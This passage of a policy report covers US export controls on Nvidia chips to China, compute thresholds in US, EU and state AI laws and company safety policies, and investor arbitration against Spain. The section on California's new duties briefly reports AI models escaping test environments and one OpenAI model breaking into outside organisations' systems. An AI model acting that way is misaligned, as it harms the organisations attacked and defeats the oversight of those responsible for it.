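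The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. The US government cleared ten Chinese companies as buyers. But Beijing restricted imports because it wanted its technology companies to use Chinese processors, and about 600,000 H200s were left in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia said in November it had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason.

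### The limit on remote access

Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in other countries. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), published in The National Law Review, reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of these chips as it became harder to send them to China. The November 2026 rule is meant to close this route by capping unlicensed remote access at 12 million TPP.

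Nvidia's H100 performs up to 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the limit corresponds to:

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 758 chips (using the unrounded TPP of 15,832)

The H200 has the same peak speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a press estimate of about 750 chips of either type. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the number at about 330 for newer Nvidia chips, which implies about 36,000 TPP per chip.

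At peak speed, 758 H100s would take about five months to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, and over four years to reach 10^26. The cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3 had about 2.7 times as much computing power as the limit allows. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power without a licence for research and smaller models, but not enough to train a leading model in a reasonable time. It can't easily avoid the limit by using several sites, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that work together.

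WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the limit of 12 million TPP is less than half the 26.9 million TPP a year that the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export without a licence. But the Diffusion Rule counted all the chips one buyer received in a year, whoever used them, while the November rule counts only computing power that goes to companies from restricted countries. A Brazilian university that rents no computing power to Chinese companies could therefore own far more than 12 million TPP without crossing the limit.

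The same rule brought back some licensing by country. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the user is an American company and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports (The National Law Review, 2026). They also need one for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved companies (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Data centres that use the chips only to recommend products or content are exempt from the remote-access limit if the exporter reports the arrangement.

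BIS had earlier advised companies that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over remote access. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. WilmerHale therefore doubts whether BIS has the legal power to impose every part of the rule.

BIS also reinterpreted its 2023 rule, which covers chips exported "for an entity" from China. It now says these words always applied if a Chinese company was the real purchaser or used more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely. Holland & Knight notes that companies that read the rule differently should report themselves. The change is strictly retroactive for these companies, since they could face penalties for arrangements they had thought lawful. A data centre below the 50% threshold can instead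 use the 90-day transition period to get any licence it needs.

### Technology, trade and scandal

The November rule came out days after Huang left Nvidia. News reports had described his relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities were investigating for possible links to Chinese intelligence. Beijing denied trying to spy on him. Rush Doshi, who directed China policy on Biden's National Security Council, said the controversy had driven the new rule.

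The scandal probably affected the timing more than the content. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* describes a long-expected measure, and the House had passed a bill on the same subject ten months earlier. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Officials who favoured tighter controls had apparently been losing the argument with the Commerce Department until Huang's departure weakened the other side.

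| Change | Technical reason | What best explains the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Computers, 1994 and 1996 | Faster computers | End of the Cold War |
| Computers, 1999 to 2001 | Faster processors and clusters | Technology, delayed by the waiting period |
| Computers, 2002 | New servers, most of them not yet on sale | Request from manufacturers |
| AI chips, October 2023 | Chips designed around the 2022 limits | The same |
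| Diffusion Rule dropped, May 2025 | None | New administration, lobbying, foreign complaints |
| H20 restricted, April 2025 | Growing use of finished models | Unclear, during a tariff dispute with China |
| H20 allowed, July 2025 | None | Trade talks with China |
| H200 allowed, January 2026 | Faster chips on sale elsewhere | Talks with Xi, lobbying by Nvidia |
| Remote access limited, November 2026 | Growth of rented computing abroad | Long preparation, then a scandal |

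The table is simplified, because the changes usually had several causes. The H200 decision would have been much harder to defend if Nvidia hadn't had faster chips to sell to everyone else. Technology made that loosening possible, but it doesn't explain why the decision came after a meeting with Xi, or why the government had restricted a chip with a seventh of the H200's speed eight months earlier.

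The computer limits of the 1990s were easier to plan around because they only rose. An exporter that couldn't get a licence one year could expect to need none a few years later. Exporters can't count on the AI limits rising in the same way. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply and lost money on it, and data-centre operators in Malaysia built for customers they now need a licence to serve. Investors there have good reason to want a higher return from the next project, as investors in Spanish solar power did after 2010.

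One explanation for the difference is that the purpose of the controls has changed. The 1990s limits were mainly meant to keep the most powerful machines out of foreign weapons programmes, and officials accepted that ordinary computers would spread. The United States can also use access to AI chips in trade negotiations, where China can offer magnets or a tariff truce in return. The export limits on these chips therefore depend partly on how much the United States wants what China is offering.

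CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that in November 2026 Trump suggested the United States could let China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. That would resemble the old practice of allowing computer exports as better machines appeared. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 is still the most advanced chip that China can buy with a licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. BIS has published no schedule or formula for allowing exports of more advanced chips, so manufacturers can't tell whether the next approval will depend on advances in chips or on the next meeting with Xi.

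## How have training-compute thresholds in AI laws and company policies changed?

No government has yet changed the training-compute figure in a major AI law after adopting it. The United States repealed an order with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and the EU has kept its threshold of 10^25. California, New York and Illinois all use 10^26. Lawmakers have changed which developers a law covers, what those developers must do and when they must start. AI companies have been more willing to revise the compute triggers in their own safety policies.

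### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to tell the federal government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No known model had used that much compute. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could perform 10^20 operations per second and whose machines were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. At peak speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

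These figures were provisional, and the order required the Commerce Department to set the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that kept the 10^26-operation threshold for models but raised the network-speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second, but it never finalized the rule.

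Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform had promised this, on the grounds that the order held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Neither complaint was about the compute threshold, so a better threshold would not have prevented the revocation. A power to update a threshold helps when technology changes, but it can't protect a rule from a president who opposes it. Executive orders are especially vulnerable because the next president can revoke them without Congress.

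A more recent Trump order sets up a voluntary scheme for frontier models but contains no compute figure. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, the order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide how much training compute brings a model into the scheme. The government can therefore change the threshold quickly, but developers can't find it in the order.

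### The EU's unchanged 10^25

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is still presumed to have high-impact capabilities, according to the AI Act Service Desk's text, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026. The Commission appears not to have changed the figure since then, though its Joint Research Centre has proposed a way to review it. Under the same article, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary", but the Commission decides when an amendment is necessary.

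The EU's compute threshold has become stricter relative to the frontier because it has stayed the same while training runs have grown. EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 floating-point operations in December 2023. If the compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold each year, those runs would be about 125 times bigger three years later.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It has to find that the model's capabilities or impact match those of models with high-impact capabilities. The criteria include the model's size, training data, scores on capability tests and number of users. The Commission could use this power on a model like DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Designation lets the Commission add one capable model without lowering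 the threshold for all the others. But somebody has to notice the model first, and its developer can't predict whether the Commission will designate it.

The Commission has set other compute thresholds in guidelines, which it can issue without a delegated act. In July 2025 it said that a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP would generally count as general-purpose if it could produce text, images or video. Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP of further training. The guidelines don't bind courts, but they affect which companies expect to have to comply.

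The 2026 amendments to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed duties that depend on what a system does rather than on how much compute went into it. According to the law firm Steptoe, the rules for high-risk systems such as recruitment software now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The amendments did not postpone the duties of general-purpose model providers, so a company that sells a recruitment tool built on its own 10^25 FLOP model got 16 more months to prepare the tool but no extra time for the model.

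The amendments did give the Commission's AI Office, which already oversaw general-purpose models, sole responsibility for supervising most systems that a provider builds on its own model. The office can inspect the provider, impose fines and order corrections. A company with a model above 10^25 may therefore face a stronger regulator even though the threshold hasn't changed.

### California's cost test and delegated power

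California's first attempt at a compute threshold was SB 1047, which the Legislature passed in 2024. The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered a version of such a model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have set the compute figures by regulation. If the agency did not act, the original figures would have stayed in force.

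The agency could not have changed the dollar figures, which would have risen each year with consumer prices. It could therefore have narrowed the law's coverage by raising the compute threshold, but it could not have widened coverage by lowering it. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so a developer would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 to reach the $100 million cost threshold. Suppose the agency had wanted to keep covering the same capability while algorithms improved threefold a year. After three years it would have lowered the compute threshold to 3.7 × 10^24, but a training run of that size costs about $2.6 million even without any fall in chip prices, so the model would have stayed exempt. Indexing the $100 million to consumer prices would have made this worse, since computing was getting cheaper while other goods were getting more expensive.

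Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quotes, he said that a law aimed only at the largest models could "give the public a false sense of security". He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a risky setting.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which used the same 10^26 threshold but imposed much lighter duties. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and to hire outside auditors, and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish information and report incidents. This suggests that Newsom objected less to the threshold than to the duties it triggered. It also fits Heim and Koessler's view that compute is a reasonable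 trigger for light duties but a poor one for heavy restrictions.

SB 53 lost its provision for updating the threshold during drafting. In its July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes a version in which the Attorney General could redefine "large developer" by regulation every year from 2027, with 10^26 as the fallback. If the Attorney General found that smaller developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to report that finding to the Legislature and could not cover those developers without a new law. The Attorney General could therefore have raised the threshold as the frontier advanced, but could not have lowered it to cover smaller models with dangerous capabilities.

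By September, lawmakers had replaced even this with the Department of Technology's yearly advice to the Legislature. The committee lists this among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. The same round of amendments:

- raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million, which the committee had added in July, to $500 million
- removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030
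- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- excluded models below the compute threshold

However, the final law broadened the definition of a catastrophe from harm to more than 100 people, as in the July draft, to harm to more than 50.

Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls the law "designed to evolve" because the yearly review addresses the risk that a fixed threshold will cover more and more developers. The Governor of California (2025) listed the review under "Responsiveness" when he signed the law. Both descriptions fit the July draft better than the final law, which guarantees only that the Legislature will receive a report.

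The department has wide freedom in what it recommends. The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto had urged lawmakers to allow changes to the metric as well as the number, and the committee says the department may propose criteria based on a model's capabilities. Under the statute, as given in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department must favour simple definitions that a developer can apply before training begins and that outsiders can check. A compute threshold is simple and can be applied before training, but a capability test is hard to apply that early.

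The California Department of Technology accepted public comments until the end of May 2026 for its first report, due by 1 January 2027. In August, the state's register, California Agency Reports, showed no report under *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, and none was publicly known by early December.

### New duties at the same threshold

California may add duties for AI companies before it reviews its 10^26 compute threshold. After a series of incidents in which AI models escaped from test environments and broke into outside systems, Newsom asked four experts for proposals, which they delivered on 18 November 2026. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists their main recommendations, including independent testing at every stage of a model's development, state power to order an emergency shutdown, and limits on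 using AI to design its own successors. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that companies would have to report a critical incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days and disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. Neither article mentions any change to the threshold.

OpenAI had itself asked for some stricter duties. In August it called for companies to monitor models during training and testing for signs that they might break into other organisations' systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. One of OpenAI's models had broken into other organisations' systems earlier in the summer.

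If the Legislature adopts the recommendations, crossing the 10^26 threshold will bring much heavier duties than it did in 2025. A developer slightly above the threshold may accept having to publish a short report, but it will object to giving the state power to shut its model down. Heavier duties also make it a more serious mistake to include a harmless model. Lawmakers could limit the stricter duties to companies above the revenue threshold, or to models that tests show to be dangerous.

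There is also a case for leaving the compute threshold unchanged for now. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence on AI risks for later policies, and treats which companies the law should cover as among the questions still open. A year of incident reports would give the department better grounds for a new definition than it had in 2025, when only a few models exceeded the threshold (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

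### New York drops its cost tests

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026) describes the original tests, and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* describes the final ones.

| | Signed in December 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
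|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute costs | Over 10^26 operations |
| Smaller model trained on a frontier model's outputs | Covered if compute costs exceeded $5 million | No separate test |
| Who has duties | Developers that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on training compute in all | All frontier developers, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |

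The compute figure is the same in both columns, but the laws cover different companies. A developer whose only large model used 1.1 × 10^26 operations and cost $80 million was outside the original law but now has to publish basic information and report incidents. A start-up that has spent $1 billion on training but earns $200 million a year has moved from the full duties to the basic ones.

The amendments also removed some smaller models from coverage. Under the original text, a large developer that used its best model to train a smaller one for $7 million had to treat both as frontier models. Now the smaller one counts only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. Casper and colleagues' proposal to include the larger model's compute in the smaller one's total would cover these models again, but neither New York nor California has adopted it.

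Hochul wanted the changes in order to match California. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* says she negotiated the switch from compute costs to revenue for this reason, and she called the result a "unified benchmark" in a statement carried by EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. Uniformity seems to have mattered more than cheaper chips, though those would also have been a good argument for dropping a fixed cost test. Legislators made these changes before any company had to comply. New York has since opened a filing portal, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November, according to National Law Review.

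Illinois also adopted the 10^26 threshold, in a law signed in July 2026, and added yearly independent audits. A Michigan bill described in Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* has no compute threshold and would instead cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model.

### The threat of federal pre-emption

Congress could override these state thresholds with a federal law, which lawyers call pre-emption, but it had not done so by December 2026. The Senate rejected a broad version by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding grants from states that had them, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues,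 2026). But an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself.

In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI, but not how people use it. Large frontier developers would have had federal duties instead of state ones. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the bill used the familiar $500 million revenue threshold and required audits every six months. The federal duties and the main limits on states would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. An expiry date forces lawmakers to revisit the terms, but companies can't know what will replace them.

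Pre-emption has become less of a threat to the state laws since Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, another bill she wrote with Obernolte, so that it would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. California's law would then mostly survive if it were stricter.

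A federal threshold could still affect the state threshold. In October David Sacks, Trump's top AI adviser in late 2025, attacked a draft bill that treated models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models and that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he argued the bill would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley. Sacks has a point if the figure stays fixed, because Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of that size cost only about $7 million. A revenue threshold like California's would answer much of his objection.

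If Congress adopted a threshold of 10^25 operations, California's Department of Technology would have to recommend the same definition as far as it was consistent with SB 53's purposes. It might not be consistent, because by late 2026 a model trained with 10^25 operations was well behind the frontier.

### Compute triggers in company policies

Some AI companies wrote compute triggers into their safety policies before any of these state laws passed. These triggers were based on how much compute had grown rather than on a fixed total. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published that December, required tests at every twofold increase and after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's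 first framework, of May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase.

A multiple doesn't go out of date as a fixed threshold does, because the company always measures from the last model it tested. If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, the time in months between tests at a multiple of m is:

12 × ln m / ln G

With training runs growing 4.5 times a year and algorithms improving threefold a year, G is 13.5. OpenAI's trigger would then require tests about every three months, Anthropic's about every six and Google DeepMind's about every eight. If algorithms improved tenfold a year instead, these intervals would shrink by about a third under the same policies.

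With such a trigger, the company has to estimate effective compute itself, even though published estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. Effective compute is also hard to define for gains that come after pre-training, such as those from letting a model reason for longer. To deal with this, Anthropic's first policy also required tests every three months.

Anthropic revised the schedule in October 2024, keeping the fourfold trigger but requiring a full assessment after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods instead of three. The company said that under the shorter interval, its staff had run tests often when they should have been making them more thorough. The reason is plausible, and the company gave it openly, but the change also loosened a promise shortly before post-training became much more important. Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February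 2026 and now publishes risk reports every three to six months.

OpenAI dropped its twofold trigger in the second version of its framework, in April 2025. The new version ties testing mainly to when OpenAI releases a model or significantly changes how people can use it. OpenAI said it had built automated tests to keep up with more frequent improvements. Testing at release makes sense when a model can improve a lot without a large new training run. But the old trigger could require a test halfway through training, and a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. Google DeepMind also dropped its multiple in 2025, in favour of regular testing and extra tests for models that showed an exceptional jump in capability.

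None of these companies needed anyone's permission to change its policy. SB 53 has since made such changes a little harder. A company above both of the law's thresholds must publish a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities. It can still loosen that framework, but it must publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days. It must also send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. The maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company covered by these rules, so bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent.

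State laws have begun to shape company policies in other ways. OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, on the day the Illinois House passed its bill, and designed it to fit the requirements of all three states, according to Mondaq.

### Why the numbers in laws have stayed put

| Law or policy | Compute figure | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, never revised | Repealed in January 2025 |
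| EU AI Act | 10^25, unchanged | High-risk duties delayed, AI Office strengthened |
| California, SB 1047 to SB 53 | 10^26 in both | Revenue test instead of cost test, lighter duties, no delegated power |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 before and after | Cost tests dropped, revenue test added |
| Anthropic's policy, October 2024 | Fourfold, kept | Longer interval for post-training gains |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Twofold, dropped | Tests tied mainly to release |

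One reason is that the largest developers have little to gain from a higher compute threshold. A company training the world's biggest models would exceed 10^27 as well as 10^26, so it lobbies over duties, penalties and deadlines instead. Smaller developers have more reason to care about the compute threshold, but the revenue thresholds already exempt them from the heavier duties.

Each state's choice of threshold also depends on the other states, because their laws apply to any model available to their residents, wherever the developer is based. If California alone raised its threshold to 10^27 operations, a developer that trained a model with 5 × 10^26 would still have to comply in New York and Illinois. Lowering it to 10^25 alone would add duties for developers across the country and end the uniformity that Hochul negotiated for. The first state to change its threshold therefore gets less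 benefit or more opposition than it would if the others changed theirs too.

Legislators may still update these figures. SB 53 has been in force only since January 2026, and the New York act hasn't taken effect. The Commission has had its power for longer, but it could reasonably have waited to see how the first rules worked. Pressure to update the figures will grow as training gets cheaper. If performance per dollar keeps rising 49% a year, a run of 10^26 operations that cost $70 million in 2024 will cost about $21 million in 2027, which companies that legislators didn't intend to classify as frontier developers could afford.

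## Can contracts, courts and treaties hold a government to its promise?

Courts and treaties can make a government pay for breaking a promise, but often only years later and only to someone who lost money. Investors have won 27 arbitration cases against Spain over its cuts to renewable-energy payments, but Spain had paid very little of the compensation by late 2026. British solar companies had more success in ordinary courts, and Britain now supports large renewable projects through contracts. Similar contracts could protect payments to data centres, but they would do little for the public if a government weakened an AI safety rule.

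### Four legal routes

An investor can start with the domestic courts. Judges can overturn a change if the government lacked the power to make it or skipped a required procedure. In many countries, they can also overturn a change that interferes with property without good reason. But they seldom treat a subsidy law as a promise never to amend it. According to Silván and Manzanedo (2025) in *Investor-State Arbitration 2025*, Spanish courts dismissed virtually all the claims over the subsidy cuts of 2010 to 2014. American courts also presume that a statute sets policy rather than creating a contract. Data-centre owners in Washington State would have to overcome that presumption if they sued for breach of contract over the new tax on replacement servers.

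A contract with a public body gives the investor a stronger claim, because a court can award damages even if the new policy is lawful. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the government had promised favourable accounting rules to savings banks that took over failing rivals, and Congress then abolished those rules. The Supreme Court held that Congress could change the law but that the government had to pay for breaking its contracts.

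English law makes an exception for some matters of state. During the First World War, Britain promised the owners of a Swedish ship, the *Amphitrite*, that the ship could leave port if it carried approved cargo, but then detained it. A judge ruled in 1921 that the government could not bind its future actions on such matters, though it could make binding commercial contracts. By that reasoning, a promise to pay for computing time should hold, but a promise to let a data centre serve foreign customers might not.

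A stabilisation clause is a contract term that protects an investor from later changes in the law. Some clauses freeze the law as it stood when the parties signed. Others let the law change but require the government to restore the investor's expected profit. Under the second kind, if a new rule cost a data centre €2 million a year, the government might have to pay that sum or extend the contract. Stabilisation clauses are common in oil and mining. In 1977 an arbitrator relied partly on such a clause in ruling that Libya had broken its agreements with two American oil companies by nationalising their concessions.

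A treaty can protect a foreign investor who has no contract with the government. The Energy Charter Treaty of 1994 requires members to give "fair and equitable treatment" to investors from other member countries. It also lets those investors take disputes to arbitration, where a panel, usually of three people, decides the case instead of a national court. Companies can't use such a treaty against their own government, so Intel could not have used one to resist the US government's demand for shares.

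### How tribunals judged Spain's cuts

Spain faced more than 50 claims under the treaty, worth over €10 billion in total, according to Chambers' *Investor-State Arbitration 2025* (2025). Daily Jus' *2025 arbitration year in review spain* (2026) counts 27 defeats for Spain, which was still challenging some of them.

The treaty doesn't say exactly what fair and equitable treatment requires, and tribunals disagreed about what investors could reasonably have expected. In 2016 the first tribunal to rule rejected a claim over Spain's 2010 cuts, partly because Spain had made no specific promise to the investors. Others held that the 2013 reform broke the treaty because it replaced the whole system investors had relied on. Still others thought Spain had promised only a reasonable return.

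Suppose a plant earned 11 a year under the old tariff and earns 8 after the reform, while a reasonable return would require 9. A tribunal that protects the old tariff would find a loss of 3 a year, and one that protects a reasonable return would find a loss of 1. A tribunal that requires a specific promise might find no breach. Tribunals don't have to follow each other's decisions, and no appeal court settles their differences.

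The investors had also bought different kinds of plant at different times, so some of the variation reflects the facts of each case. The case list kept by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, shows how far apart the results were:

| Case | Claimed | Awarded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordoba Beheer | €6.9 million | €6.8 million | Investor won |
| Biram | €69.0 million | €47.3 million | Investor won |
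| EDF | €52.8 million | €29.6 million | Investor won |
| Mitsui | €199.0 million | €31.5 million | Investor won |
| Portigon | €122.8 million | Nothing | Breach but no damages |
| FREIF Eurowind | €99.4 million | Nothing | Claims dismissed |
| European Solar Farms | €45.1 million | Nothing | Tribunal found it had no power to decide |

The largest award, €290.6 million, went to Dutch subsidiaries of the American energy company NextEra, which had invested about €750 million. Libertad Digital's *E.ON denuncia a España en EEUU por los impagos de las renovables* (2026) lists the next two as €262 million for the British fund Eiser and €253.8 million for the German company E.ON.

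### The Antin award

In 2011 the French investment firm Antin bought 45% of two solar-thermal plants near Granada through companies in Luxembourg and the Netherlands. It said it had invested €139.5 million. After the 2013 reform, Antin took Spain to a tribunal at the World Bank Group's International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID). The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2025/1235* (2025) describes how the tribunal calculated its award.

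The tribunal ruled in 2018 that Spain had not treated Antin fairly. It based the damages on the income the plants would lose after June 2014. Antin put this at €137 million, assuming the plants would run for 35 to 40 years. The tribunal thought 25 years was more realistic and cut the amount by €36 million, to €101 million. With interest of 2.07% a year, compounded monthly, the award had grown to about €131 million by late November 2026.

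Spain later gave the Commission figures that cast doubt on the size of the loss. From 2014 to 2020, one plant received about €15 million more in support than the old scheme would have paid, and the other about €11 million less. Spain also estimated that the plants would return about 7.3% to 7.4% without the award, and 9.0% to 9.2% with the award and interest. Target returns under the old scheme were up to 8% for solar-thermal plants on a fixed tariff, and 7% to 11% for those on a premium.

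These are Spain's own calculations, and they don't show what Antin earned on the price it paid. Antin sold its share in 2017 for €75.2 million, a little over half of what it said it had invested, though it had also received income before the sale. Still, Spain's calculations show how much an award can depend on forecasts made soon after a cut.

### Why Spain could not pay under EU law

The EU's Court of Justice objects to this kind of arbitration when the investor comes from another EU country, because a tribunal may have to interpret EU law but, unlike a national court, can't refer questions to the Court. It ruled in *Achmea* (2018) that EU countries can't agree to such arbitration in treaties between themselves, and in *Komstroy* (2021) it extended that reasoning to the Energy Charter Treaty. Most tribunals have disagreed. The tribunal hearing a claim by the Luxembourg company 9REN pointed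 out that the treaty's text makes no exception for disputes within the EU.

The Commission also objected under the EU's state aid rules. Governments generally need its approval for subsidies that could distort competition, and Spain never asked for approval of its 2007 tariffs. The Commission therefore considers compensation for losing those tariffs to be unapproved aid too. In March 2025 it ordered Spain not to pay Antin, to recover anything Antin collected by seizing assets abroad, and to try to stop Antin from enforcing the award anywhere.

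Antin's supporters argued that investors had legitimately expected payment. The Commission replied that it had warned in 2017, before the award, that it would treat such compensation as aid. But Antin had invested six years before that warning. Spain had failed to get its promise approved, and the lack of approval later became a reason not to pay. A company that receives a subsidy for chips or computing from an EU government should therefore check that the Commission has approved the subsidy before building anything.

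The state-aid objection may fail. On 19 November 2026, Athanasios Rantos, an adviser to the Court of Justice, gave an opinion in a Romanian case about tax incentives that the government had ended early. He argued that compensating an investor for harm isn't the same as restoring the lost subsidy, according to Libertad Digital's *La UE tumba la excusa de Sánchez para seguir impagando los laudos* (2026). The judges don't have to follow his opinion, and even if they do, investors from other EU countries will still face the *Komstroy* ruling.

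Investors from outside the EU have a better chance of being paid. OKDiario's *El abogado general del Tribunal de Justicia Europeo tumba la tesis* reports that Spain paid €32.95 million to the Japanese company JGC, but that the European Commission opened an investigation into the payment in August 2026. Micheletti's *EU probes Romanian payout in green energy arbitration case* (2026) reports that the Commission is also investigating whether Romania can pay €42 million to ten solar investors who won a similar case.

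### Enforcement abroad

Investors have had more success in courts outside the EU. The United States has not joined the Energy Charter Treaty, but it has joined two conventions that require it to enforce certain foreign awards. An investor first asks an American court to confirm an award as a judgment, and can then try to seize Spanish assets. In August 2024 the D.C. Circuit held in *NextEra Energy Global Holdings B.V. v. Kingdom of Spain* that Spain's sovereign immunity did not prevent American courts from confirming the awards.

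The American government told the Supreme Court that this ruling was "incorrect" but advised it not to take the case, according to Mealey's *United States Says High Court Need Not Review Intra-EU Arbitration Against Spain* (2026). The Court rejected Spain's petition on 29 June 2026. El Español's *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España* (2026) reports that investors had won 13 American judgments by October, though Spain was still appealing some of them.

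In one of these cases, a judge rejected the argument that EU law prevented payment. The judge pointed out that Spain had never formally asked the Commission for permission to pay, according to Cándido in *US authorises new seizures against Spain worth another 41 million euros*. The award in that case had grown from €28 million to about €41 million with interest and costs.

The Federal Court of Australia ordered Spain to pay about €469 million on four awards, including NextEra's. In March 2026 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Spain could not use state immunity to stop British courts from recognising ICSID awards (Lee, 2026, *UK Supreme Court Confirms Sovereign Immunity Is No Defence*). The ruling does not cover the seizure of assets.

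Seizing assets is harder, because the law generally protects property that a state uses for public purposes. In Belgium, the American fund Blasket, which has bought most of the claims, froze €75.76 million owed to Spain's state air-navigation company. UA.News' *Belgian court lifts freeze on €75.76m in Spanish assets* reports that a court later lifted the freeze. But in April 2026 a Dutch court let another creditor seize the building of Spain's cultural institute in Utrecht, so courts within the EU have not been consistent.

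The affected companies counted 27 unpaid awards in October, worth about €1.75 billion plus €595 million in extra costs, according to Economía Digital's *España pierde en Singapur la batalla por los 291 millones* (2026). A separate compliance index counts 25. By November, Libertad Digital put the total debt at €2.367 billion. That is less than Spain spent on solar subsidies in 2010 alone, so even if Spain paid in full, it would keep some of what it saved by cutting them. The threat of arbitration is a weak deterrent if a government can save that much by breaking its promise and then delay payment for a decade.

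Delay also makes an award worth less to the winner. Suppose an investor with a €100 million award has a 50% chance of collecting it, plus 2% annual interest, in ten years. At a discount rate of 8%, the award is worth about €28 million today. An investor planning a new project should count on only a fraction of what a tribunal might award.

### Leaving the treaty

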